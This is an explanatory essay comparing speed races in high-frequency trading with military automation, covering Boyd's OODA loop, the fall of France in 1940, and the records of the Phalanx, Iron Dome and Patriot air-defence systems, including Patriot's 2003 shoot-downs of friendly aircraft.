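# Does faster automated decision-making bring advantage or instability? Evidence from war and markets

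## What does it mean for a machine to decide faster, and faster than whom?

Automated decision-making means letting a machine make a choice and act on it within limits that people have set beforehand. Armed forces and trading firms both use it extensively, largely because machines react sooner than people and don't get tired. Whether such a machine benefits the party that runs it is a separate question from whether widespread use of such machines leads to stability or instability. Arguments about both questions tend to go wrong early because "speed" can mean several things.

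The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for a threat, detect it, evaluate it, track it, fire, and assess whether it has made the kill, all without human help. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, so a full magazine lasts about 21 seconds. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, which leaves officers little time to discuss whether to fire.

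Futures on the S&P 500, which are contracts tied to an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago. When their price jumps, the prices quoted for everything else linked to the index are suddenly out of date, and trading algorithms around the world race to trade at those old prices before the traders who quoted them can withdraw them. The profit from winning is called latency arbitrage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied such races in nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out. In the average share of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, a race took place about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2.

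Both machines act sooner than any person could. But the gun has to beat a missile, and the algorithm has to beat other algorithms.

### Some vocabulary from markets

Liquidity is the ease of trading a sizeable amount without moving the price much. Most exchanges keep an order book, a running list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks). The exchange accepts the best-priced offers first and breaks ties by time of arrival (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 50,000 shares that last traded at £10. If buyers are waiting for 60,000 shares at £9.99, the fund gives up a penny a share. If they want only 5,000 at that price, and the next bids are at £9.95 and £9.80, the sale drives the price down. Liquidity therefore depends on how many offers are near the current price, and the people who made those offers can usually cancel them.

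Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and who earn the difference. Börse Frankfurt's glossary entry *market maker* describes them as smoothing out the irregular flow of investors' orders by stepping in when a seller turns up and no buyer does. A market maker might bid £9.99 for a share and ask £10.01, making two pence each time it buys from one investor and sells to another. If news suddenly makes the share worth £10.10, the offer to sell at £10.01 is stale, and whoever takes it first gains nine pence at the market maker's expense. The market maker and its rivals therefore both want speed, because the market maker avoids the loss only if it cancels the offer before a rival takes it.

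High-frequency trading is a type of algorithmic trading in which firms compete on reaction times far below one second. Algorithmic trading is a much wider category. Guidance from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, classes trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, other than where to send it (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). By that standard, most professional trading is now algorithmic. High-frequency firms are few, but *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that they accounted for around 30% of trading volume in Swedish shares and more than 80% of order volume. Their share of orders is higher because many of their orders never result in a trade.

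### Four things that "speed" covers

The United States had no precise legal definition of high-frequency trading when the Congressional Research Service published *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). European law has one, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority repeats in its glossary entry *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*. The definition has three parts: infrastructure meant to cut delays, such as a firm's computers placed in or near the exchange's building; a system that handles individual orders without human intervention; and a high rate of messages. A machine can have any one of these features without the others. Continuous operation is a fourth feature, which the definition leaves out.

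Latency is the delay between an event and a system's response to it, measured for a single decision. Measuring it takes some judgement. Baron and colleagues could not look inside trading firms, so they measured the time between somebody accepting one of a firm's standing offers and the firm's next active trade in the same share. From thousands of these gaps, they used the fastest one in a thousand. That figure shows how quickly a firm can respond at its best, which may be quite different from how quickly it usually responds.

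The number of decisions a system makes per hour is separate from the time it takes to make each one. A system that spends a minute on each decision can still make thousands an hour if enough copies of it run side by side. The British rule, in Better Regulation's copy of *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, treats an average of two messages a second in a single instrument as a high rate. That comes to 7,200 an hour, more than any person could manage, yet half a second between messages is a long time by the standards of the London races. The same distinction appears in weapons policy. A 2012 Department of Defense directive, since updated, allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves a person too little time to decide, while a saturation attack involves too many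 targets for the people available, even if each target alone would leave enough time.

Continuous operation means that a machine runs day and night without a person approving each step. It has little to do with reaction time. The Stockholm exchange opens from 9:00 to 17:25 on weekdays, so some of the fastest automated trading systems ever built are idle there for three quarters of the week. A surveillance system that takes ten minutes to assess each alarm is slow, but if it runs continuously, it covers the hours when nobody would otherwise be watching.

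That leaves human review, where military usage has a vocabulary of its own. The "loop" is the cycle from sensing to acting, which military theorists usually describe with John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the American terms:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
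- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself, and operators can monitor it and halt it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's wording, which also counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can fire without further input. That seems to describe the operator's role accurately. An operator in the loop gives permission to fire, while an operator on the loop holds a veto, which is useful only if there is enough time to use it. The Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second at a missile, so an operator who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and stop the gun has let it fire 150 rounds.

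Review and latency are separate, since a firm can buy faster computers and still have a trader approve every order. People often confuse the two because waiting for approval is usually the longest delay in the chain. A trader's approval also doesn't settle who made the decision. ESMA holds that trading remains algorithmic even when a trader must authorise the orders, because the computer has still determined what is in them. The terminology is not fixed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate the categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

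### By the clock, or compared with a rival

Absolute speed is measured by the clock, and relative speed is measured against rivals. Which one matters depends on whether the machine faces a deadline or a race. The Phalanx gun faces a deadline because it must respond before an incoming missile hits the ship. If it does, the ship survives, however fast other navies' guns are. The trading algorithm is in a race, so it gains nothing by arriving in ten microseconds if a rival arrives in nine.

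Baron and colleagues studied trades in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They identified 16 high-frequency firms and measured each one's latency both in absolute time and by rank among the others. Rank, rather than absolute latency, explained the differences in trading revenue. The five fastest firms earned substantially more than the rest, and the single fastest earned the most. The faster firms earned more because they captured more trades, not because they made more per krona traded.

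Firms might have fast computers because they are successful, rather than the other way round. To help separate the two, the researchers also looked at two upgrades that the Stockholm exchange offered, in 2011 and 2012, to firms with computers on its premises. Some firms rose in the speed ranking as a result and others fell, and those that rose improved their trading performance. Because firms chose whether to buy the upgrades, this was not a proper experiment, but it is much stronger evidence than simply comparing fast firms with slow ones.

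A gain in relative speed disappears once rivals match it. Romero recounts that in 2010 a new $300 million fibre-optic cable cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. By some reports, firms paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. Suppose five equally fast firms trade between the two cities, and each wins about one race in five. If one of them rents a line, it wins nearly every race until the other four rent lines as well. All five are then three milliseconds faster, but each is back to winning about one race in five, and together they pay up to $1.5 million a month. None of them can stop, because the first to give up its line would start losing every race. Within a few years of the cable's opening, trading firms were moving to microwave towers, and the cable looked obsolete.

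Economists call this a positional externality, because a firm that moves up the ranking pushes another down. The profit at stake need not shrink as firms get faster. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, whose work Romero summarises, followed two securities that track the same American index and counted the moments when their prices briefly diverged. The median opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but an opportunity was as profitable as before. Even if two messages arrived at the same moment, one would still win, because an exchange processes messages one at a time. Aquilina and colleagues found that in about 4% of the London races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one and won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

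Rivals don't always catch up. In Sweden, revenue stayed concentrated in a few firms for all five years, and newcomers were typically slower and more likely to leave. An advantage in relative speed lasts until rivals match it, which may take a month or many years. Deadlines can also change. If missile designers respond to better guns with faster missiles, a rival is setting the navy's deadline, and the navy is in a race in which each round takes years.

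### Advantage for whom, and what counts as unstable

The controller of an automated system is the person, firm or state on whose behalf it acts. Advantage for the controller means being better off overall with the machine than without it. Advantage over rivals means doing better than they do, which is possible even if the controller ends up worse off, as long as its rivals end up worse off still. The whole system includes everyone the outcome affects, such as investors who know nothing about high-speed trading, or both sides in a war and the civilians between them. Military officers use "decision advantage" to mean knowing, deciding and acting sooner or better than an opponent. This is an advantage over rivals, and it doesn't take the whole system into account.

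In markets, speed can benefit a firm without benefiting the system. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the move from trading floors to computers has on the whole made trading cheaper, which helped the system. But they regard the race for the last few microseconds as wasteful for the system because it acts like a tax on liquidity, even though the firm that wins the race gains. Whether speed pays therefore depends on which kind of speed is meant and whether the gains are measured for the firm or for the market as a whole.

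Instability is a disturbance that grows instead of dying out. The disturbance might be a mistyped order or a false echo on a radar screen. Other machines react to it, and still others react to those reactions. The disturbance grows if the reactions get larger at each step, which depends on what engineers call the feedback gain. A runaway interaction is a chain of growing reactions that no participant intended and none can stop alone. A gun that shoots down the wrong aircraft has failed terribly, but this definition counts the failure as instability only if another party's machine responds to it.

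A system can therefore have both advantage and instability at once. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, found that algorithms had improved liquidity and many other measures of market quality in normal conditions. It also noted studies indicating that some types of algorithmic trading may worsen periods of unusual stress. The table gives one example of each combination; the two on the right are hypothetical.

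| | Disturbances die out | Disturbances grow |
|---|---|---|
| **Each user gains** | Trading algorithms on an ordinary day, with good liquidity and steady earnings | Algorithms that earn money on most days but all sell into the same fall when prices drop sharply |
| **No user gains** | Five firms that rent the same cable, in a calm market, with their ranks unchanged | A "flash war", in which opposing automated forces react to each other and escalate within minutes |

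A firm in the top right-hand corner could study its own accounts for years and find no sign of trouble, because the accounts record only what its machine earned. The fragility lies in how that machine and all the others would respond to one another in the future.

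## Why do military theorists expect the faster side to win?

On the Stockholm exchange, firms that reacted sooner than their rivals earned more. Military theorists expect speed to help armies too, and many of them got the idea from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975 and spent the next twenty years lecturing. In his slides, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, which he kept revising, he told commanders to operate "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". Tempo here means the rate and timing of a force's actions relative to what the enemy can handle. The slides are terse, and Boyd gave much of his reasoning aloud. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) contains transcripts of several of his talks, including one to Marine officers in 1989.

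Boyd thought that an army that fell far enough behind its opponent would lose the ability to make sensible decisions. That is a stronger claim about speed than a trader would make, because a firm that loses one race to make a trade can enter another a minute later.

### How a dogfight became a theory of war

Boyd started from a competition he worked on in the 1970s between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. Engineers compared fighters by their energy, which a pilot can convert between height and speed. Everyone with a computer simulation had to tell Boyd which aircraft was better before seeing the flight data. The energy calculations pointed to a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily. The calculations had left out how quickly a pilot could switch from one manoeuvre to another. Boyd called these switches "fast transients".

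Boyd then looked again at the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb, accelerate and sustain a turn better than the American F-86. But the F-86 had a bubble canopy that gave its pilot a better view, and powered controls that let him switch quickly from one turn to another. When a MiG attacked from behind, the F-86 pilot could turn one way and then abruptly the other. The MiG took longer to follow and would end up in front of the F-86. Boyd acknowledged that the American pilots were also better trained, so the comparison can't show how much the controls mattered.

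Boyd then extended his argument from pilots to armies, which was a large jump. A commander needs time to form a picture of the situation, and the enemy keeps acting in the meantime. If the enemy's moves come faster than the commander's responses, each response suits a situation that no longer exists. Boyd called this a mismatch. The failed response gives the commander another problem, and he can't see why it failed, because it should have worked according to his picture. With lives at stake, people in this position get frightened and stop trusting their information and one another. They over-react, under-react or freeze, and the soldiers stop acting together even if most of them are unhurt.

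Lateness alone doesn't paralyse a headquarters, though. One whose orders always arrive three hours late is at a disadvantage, but it can learn to allow for the delay. Boyd illustrated how the problem gets worse with the example of an officer who is 80% busy with one task when his boss hands him a second and then a third, with all three still due.

A simple queue illustrates Boyd's idea, though he gave no equations for it. Suppose a headquarters needs five hours to deal with each new threat. If threats arrive every six hours, it has an hour to spare after each one. If they arrive every four hours, the backlog grows by one threat every 20 hours. After 100 hours, five threats are waiting, and a new one will have to wait about a day. A modest increase in the enemy's pace has left the headquarters unable to catch up. It could keep up by ignoring some of the threats, but it would have to know which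 ones were safe to ignore.

Only relative speed matters in this argument, so a side can gain the advantage by slowing its opponent as well as by speeding up. In his slides, Boyd recommends doing both at once. In the 1989 lecture, he said that guerrillas in Vietnam had operated very slowly but still had the faster tempo, because the American forces were too disoriented to keep up.

### The loop that Boyd eventually drew

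The popular version of the OODA loop is a circle: observe, orient, decide, act. Boyd was still describing the loop as a simple sequence in 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, written by someone who worked with him on some of the drafts. He drew the full, much less tidy version in the 1990s, not long before he died.

In Boyd's diagram, people observe outside information, changing circumstances, and feedback from their own decisions and actions. They make sense of all this in the orientation stage, drawing on their culture, genetic inheritance, experience, and habit of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Orientation leads to a decision, which Boyd labelled a hypothesis, and the decision leads to an action, which he labelled a test.

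Two more arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", lead from orientation. The first goes back to observation, because what people already believe affects where they look. A general who is sure that tanks can't cross a forest will send few scouts there. The second goes straight to action. When a child runs into the road, a driver brakes without weighing the options, and a well-trained platoon responds to fire without discussing what to do. The quickest way round the loop is therefore to skip the explicit decision, which is safe only if the orientation is good.

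Boyd applied the same reasoning to organisations. Junior officers who share their commander's training and understand his aims can act without asking, which removes the need for many messages. He expected small units to go through their loops quickly within the slower rhythm of the headquarters above them. The speed he wanted therefore came largely from trust and practice, which a force can't buy the way a trading firm buys a faster cable.

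### From manoeuvre warfare to "decision advantage"

The American services were receptive to Boyd's ideas because, after Vietnam, they had turned their attention to Europe, where Soviet forces were larger and a war of attrition looked hopeless. Manoeuvre warfare was an alternative that aimed to break up the enemy's ability to act together instead of destroying his forces piece by piece. Captain John Schmitt used Boyd's briefings as a primary reference when he wrote the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* in 1989. He described speed as a weapon and specified that it mattered only relative to the enemy's speed.

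Later documents kept the emphasis on speed but dropped much of the rest. Brown and Osinga quote *Joint Vision 2010*, in which the American Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in 1996 "OODA-loop dominance" through observing, orienting, deciding and acting much more quickly than opponents. In 2023 the Pentagon subtitled its AI adoption strategy *Accelerating Decision Advantage*. The emphasis on speed is understandable, since it is much easier to show that a new computer system has saved time than that it has improved judgement.

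The same language appears in plans to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) cites an American plan that aims for a decision cycle "faster relative to adversary abilities". Johnson also found Chinese writers in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, predicting that AI would automate the OODA loop. If both sides succeed, neither gains a speed advantage over the other.

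### A fast loop with a wrong picture

At a given accuracy, acting faster multiplies a force's gains or losses. Suppose a force acts ten times a day, gaining a point for each action that suits the situation and losing a point for each one that doesn't. If 70% of its actions are right, it gains four points a day. Doubling its tempo would double the gain to eight, but only if accuracy held up. If rushing lowered accuracy to 55%, the force would gain just two points a day, less than it did at the slower tempo. And if only 40% of its actions were right to begin with, doubling the tempo would double its daily loss from two points to four.

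Boyd knew this, which is why he described orientation as the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point on which everything else depends. He also warned against being predictable. A force that always moves at top speed gives the enemy a pattern to exploit, so it should vary its rhythm. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes an imaginary conflict in which one side understands how the other thinks and uses that knowledge to set a trap. If the other side reacts quickly, it may just walk into the trap sooner.

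Brown and Osinga argue that "go round the loop faster" summarizes Boyd fairly only at the tactical level, such as in a dogfight or a skirmish. At higher levels, he wrote more about splitting alliances, isolating the enemy from information, and giving one's own side a cause worth fighting for. This reading of Boyd seems right, but it makes his theory harder to test. If winning depends on tempo, variety, trust, morale and a good picture of the world, a historian can nearly always find that the winner had more of at least one of these.

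Decision speed is also harder to measure in armies. The ranking of the Stockholm firms used time-stamped trades, but no one has a comparable record for armies. Jim Storr, a British officer, doubted that armies even have a loop that could be timed. He pointed out that a division's operation takes about 24 hours and planning it takes at least 12, so the division's loop ought to last 36 hours or more. Yet divisions in the Gulf War of 1991 reacted far faster than that, because they watched, planned and moved at the same time. Boyd did allow for many loops running at once, which answers part of the objection but also means that "our loop is faster than theirs" has no single meaning for a whole army.

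Boyd worked mostly from secondary histories and never tested his idea against cases chosen in advance. Brown and Osinga, who admire him, accept that he used history selectively to support patterns he had first seen in air combat. His account of how a slower side might collapse is still plausible, but his examples can't show how often speed decides wars, because he picked many of them for being fast victories.

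### Two other explanations of victory

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used the word friction for the countless small things that go wrong in war, such as rain, lost messages, exhausted horses and a battalion taking the wrong road. Everything in war is simple, he wrote, but the simplest thing is difficult. On this view, the winner is often the side whose plans still work after a good deal has gone wrong. Boyd gave friction a more general meaning, closer to disorder, and advised commanders to reduce their own and increase the enemy's. The two accounts can disagree about the effects of speed. Boyd thought it mainly creates disorder on the other side, but a force that hurries also adds to its own friction because more of its vehicles break down, it outruns its fuel and it loses touch with neighbouring units.

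The American political scientist Stephen Biddle offered a more direct rival explanation in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that since about 1918, modern firepower has destroyed any force that moves in the open, and that success depends on whether troops know how to survive it, a skill he called force employment. Attackers need cover, dispersion, suppressive fire, and small units that can manoeuvre independently. Defenders need depth and reserves, so that an attacker who breaks through one line meets another. One of his test cases was Operation Goodwood in July 1944, in which three British armoured divisions attacked in Normandy behind one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war. The Germans had arranged their defences in depth and stopped the attack after about seven miles.

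Biddle's theory implies that a fast attack works against a defender who has put all its forces at the front and kept no reserves. Against a deep defence, speed only brings the attacker to the next line of anti-tank guns sooner. Boyd might answer that a paralysed headquarters can't use its reserves, however well placed they are. In the most famous case, the slow side was also badly deployed, so choosing between the two explanations means working out which failing did the damage.

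### France, 1940

Boyd's first example in his slides is the fall of France, which he describes as blitzkrieg against a "Maginot Line mentality". The Maginot Line was a line of French forts along the German border. Boyd told the Marines that the trouble was the slow pace of thinking that went with the forts, and that the forts themselves weren't so bad.

Germany attacked on May 10, 1940. The best French and British divisions advanced into Belgium to meet what they took for the main attack. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French had defended lightly. They reached the river Meuse on May 12, crossed it at Sedan the next day, and arrived at the English Channel on May 20, cutting off the armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on June 22. The Allies had started with more tanks than the Germans, and many French tanks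 had thicker armour and bigger guns.

Some of what happened at Sedan fits the account Boyd gave in his lectures. On the evening of May 13, a rumour spread among French artillerymen that German tanks were behind them at the village of Bulson. Many of the gunners fled, although no German tank had yet crossed the river. French commanders spent most of that night organising a counter-attack, and by the time it began in the morning, the tanks had arrived. General Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, had no radio at his headquarters near Paris.

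Historians disagree about how much tempo contributed to the victory and where it came from. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German military historian, argued in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that there was no blitzkrieg doctrine. Only about one German division in ten was fully motorised, and the rest of the army marched on foot, with horses pulling much of its equipment. The speed came from a few commanders such as Heinz Guderian, who kept going when their superiors wanted them to stop. In Boyd's terms, their tanks moved faster than the German high command, as well as the French, could observe and decide. The German high command was so alarmed by its own success that it halted the tanks more than once, most famously on May 24, just short of Dunkirk. More than 300,000 Allied soldiers then escaped by sea.

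Ernest May, an American historian, put more weight on what each side had expected. In *Strange Victory* (2000), he argued that German intelligence officers studied how the French would react and correctly predicted that they would be slow to notice the real attack. French leaders gave much less thought to how the Germans might surprise them. If May is right, the Germans had the better orientation months before the fighting and used speed to exploit it. Robert Doughty, who wrote several books on the French army of the period, emphasised its doctrine of methodical battle, which trained it to move slowly, with tight central control and careful preparation.

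The French deployment also explains a good deal of the defeat. Gamelin had sent the Seventh Army, a large part of his mobile reserve, to the far end of the front to link up with the Dutch. When the Germans broke through at Sedan, the French had few reserves behind it to stop them. Under Biddle's theory, this lack of depth would be an important cause of the defeat. By early June the French had learned to defend in depth. On the Somme and the Aisne they fought from fortified villages that could hold out after tanks had passed them, and they delayed some of the German armour for days. But by then they had lost many of their best divisions and were heavily outnumbered.

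A slower German advance would probably have failed, because the French would have had time to bring up troops and close the gap. Tempo mattered so much because the Allies had misjudged the direction of the attack and had few reserves in the right place. The following year, the same army attacked the Soviet Union, advanced much farther than it had in France, and took some three million prisoners in six months. Many Soviet headquarters were as confused as the French had been. But the country had space to retreat into and kept raising new divisions, and it did not collapse.

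### Cheap prediction and expensive judgement

If orientation matters more than raw speed, the value of automation depends on which parts of the loop a machine can do. In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat machine learning as a way to lower the cost of prediction. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether the shape in an image is a tank or where a missile will be in two seconds. A decision also requires judgement, which means working out what matters and how much. When prediction gets cheaper, people use more of it, and good data and judgement become more valuable.

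Suppose a system estimates an 80% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Whether a ship's captain should fire depends on how bad each mistake would be. If shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the captain should fire only when the probability is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. More sensors may improve the probability estimate, but they don't determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

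Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to do well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. They call it premature where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine will then move efficiently in the wrong direction. They also expect enemies to attack the data and exploit disagreements about goals, so they predict wars with more uncertainty and organisational friction rather than short contests between robots. Their argument applies economic reasoning to military tasks, so it does not estimate the size of the effect. It does explain why faster predictions may not speed up a headquarters overall if its officers spend the time saved arguing about what to do.

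Johnson doubts that armies can let machines predict while leaving judgment to people, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own. He cites research in which people deferred to machines more when a task was demanding, stressful and short of time. A commander most wants a fast machine under those conditions, but they also make his approval the least reliable check on its answer. Johnson also argues that limiting AI to small tactical matters does not make it safe. A tactical choice, such as which target to strike, can change the course of a war, and a machine that ranks the targets influences that choice even if an officer makes it.

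Johnson's wider criticism is that algorithms lack what Boyd meant by orientation. They learn from past data, but an enemy has every reason to do something that isn't in the data, and there are no records of a nuclear war to train on. Parts of this criticism are dated, because Johnson was writing in 2022 about systems that played StarCraft or flew simulated dogfights, and today's general-purpose models handle unfamiliar problems far better than he expected machines to. His argument about automation bias still applies to capable machines. Officers may well defer more to a machine that is usually right, and so be less prepared when it is wrong.

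### From a loop to a straight line

White (2026), a deputy director at the U.S. Army War College, raised a newer version of the worry in November, arguing that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line in three stages. First, machines merge observing and orienting into "recognition". The F-35 fighter, for example, combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, machines move from recognising what is happening to predicting what might happen. Finally, the decision becomes the bottleneck, and the machine goes directly from prediction to action.

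In this last stage, which White calls "predict-act", the system produces a single forecast with a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the system acts without a human decision in between. The commander's job is then to set the threshold beforehand. White thinks this changes how a side gains an advantage. Boyd wanted to present the enemy with problems faster than he could solve them, while a predict-act system is meant to stop the enemy's move before he makes it. The system may do this without explaining why he would make that move, and an enemy who learns what triggers it can trigger it on purpose. White also fears that two such systems could set each other off in a crisis.

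He does not propose going back, but recommends that commanders demand near-certainty in a tense standoff and accept lower confidence when defending against a fast attack. This is the airliner calculation with different consequences. He also wants restraint to be the default when there is uncertainty, teams to try to fool their own side's systems, and staff to face surprise tests in which they reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

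Readers who commented on the article objected that White had used the wrong version of Boyd's loop. If orientation were only the second of four steps, merging it with observation would speed up the loop. In Boyd's full diagram, however, orientation influences every other part, including what people notice. One reader argued that a tailored picture on a visor improves observation but may lead the pilot to bypass orientation altogether. The same reader thought that White had misused the work of Gary Klein, a psychologist who found that experienced commanders recognise a pattern and act on it without comparing options. Automating that recognition doesn't automate the other things Klein's experts do, which include noticing when something expected is missing, imagining how a plan might fail, and building a story that explains what they are seeing.

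The objection describes Boyd's final diagram accurately, but it is a little unfair to White, because Boyd himself was still teaching the sequence in 1989. Predict-act resembles a shortcut in the full diagram that goes from orientation to action without an explicit decision. They differ in whether anything revises the orientation while the shortcut is in use. An experienced officer who acts on instinct can be surprised by the result and change his mind about the enemy, but a model with fixed training data and a fixed threshold will do the same thing next time, even if the result was bad.

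Few real systems are straight lines in the strict sense. Even the Phalanx gun, one of White's examples, gets feedback, though only about whether the missile is still flying. Nothing in its cycle checks whether the ship is at war. This is reasonable for a gun with a few seconds to save the ship, because the physics of a missile's flight won't change overnight, as an opponent's intentions might.

### When the theory predicts an advantage

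With these corrections, Boyd's argument predicts an advantage only if the gap in tempo is large enough that the opponent can't finish responding before the situation changes again. A headquarters that needs five hours per threat can keep up with an enemy who speeds up from one move every eight hours to one every six, but it falls further behind with each move if the enemy acts every four. In markets, by contrast, an algorithm that is a millionth of a second ahead can take all the profit.

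The moves also have to threaten something the opponent must respond to. A defender with depth and reserves can leave some of them unanswered. The faster side has to keep its own picture accurate at the higher tempo, which requires feedback on whether its actions are working and a person or system able to change course when they aren't. Its fuel supply, neighbouring units and superiors also have to keep up, and in 1940 the superiors barely did.

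Finally, the faster side has to win before its opponent recovers or becomes just as fast. Germany defeated France in six weeks, but the Soviet Union survived the first six months and won. A new algorithm may let an army act faster than its opponent, but that lead is worth most in a short fight, and the opponent can influence how long the fight lasts.

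## What has machine speed achieved in actual combat?

Combat provides less precise evidence about Boyd's theory than trading does. Armed forces publish few figures about their automated systems, most of those figures come from people who sell or command the systems, and nobody can refight a battle with slower machines to compare the results. The evidence is clearest for close defence, where a machine has seconds to stop an incoming weapon.

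### Seconds of warning

A ship's radar 16 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 4 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away, because the missile is below the horizon. At the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 75 seconds, and at two and a half times that speed it takes about 30. The ship first tries to hit it with longer-range missiles. If they miss, the Phalanx gun fires at it over the last two kilometres or so, which leaves too little time for an officer to approve the shot.

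Navies therefore decide beforehand, with the captain choosing when to switch the gun to automatic and the gun's settings determining what counts as a threat. In January 2024, a cruise missile launched from Yemen came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. The US Navy's Aegis system, which directs missiles at longer ranges, lets crews choose a mode, from approving every shot to letting the system fire at anything that meets preset criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack, but even it would exempt time-critical defences.

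Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, has similarly little time to intercept rockets and shells, because a rocket from Gaza can reach the town of Sderot in about 15 seconds. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so crews can ignore the ones heading for open fields and save interceptors for the rest. Israeli officials usually put the success rate at around 90%, but they publish too little data for outsiders to check that figure.

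These systems work because very little else looks like their targets. An incoming missile is small, fast and heading straight for the ship, so the machine only has to judge how an object is moving, not what anyone intends. The crew can keep the gun switched off when no attack is likely, and its short range limits the damage from a mistake. Mistakes have still happened when something unexpected was nearby. In 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996, a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target.

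Human approval isn't necessarily safer when time is short. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Data recorded by the ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing, while crew members were reporting that it was descending towards them.

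### Nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it had far more to classify than a ship's gun does. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

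This error rate looks high as a share of engagements but low as a share of friendly flights. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army review of how well the system suited its operators, counted 11 engagements by American units. Two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,000. The board thought the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times and the computers misclassified only one observation in a million, the list of targets would still have included two friendly aircraft alongside nine enemy missiles.

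The real system misidentified both aircraft. Its computers took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The coded radio signals that should have identified both as friendly worked very poorly, as they had in many exercises. The board also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a month with nine missiles and many friendly aircraft.

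Crews also had more time than they would on a ship. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight time of one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, as three to four minutes. The slides also explain why crews might still fire readily: failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while hitting an aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill a thousand people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing makes sense even at a 1% chance that the missile is real. But an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery, so the crew that fired at the Tornado needed to be far more certain. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were much too loose for the known threat from Iraq. The board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

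The crew's training gave them little reason to wait. Hawley writes that Patriot's culture after the 1991 Gulf War emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had already shown that the computers misclassified some targets, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem, and crews were not warned about it in training. They practised routine drills and became good at them. An Army inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

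Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators, and I think his account supports him.

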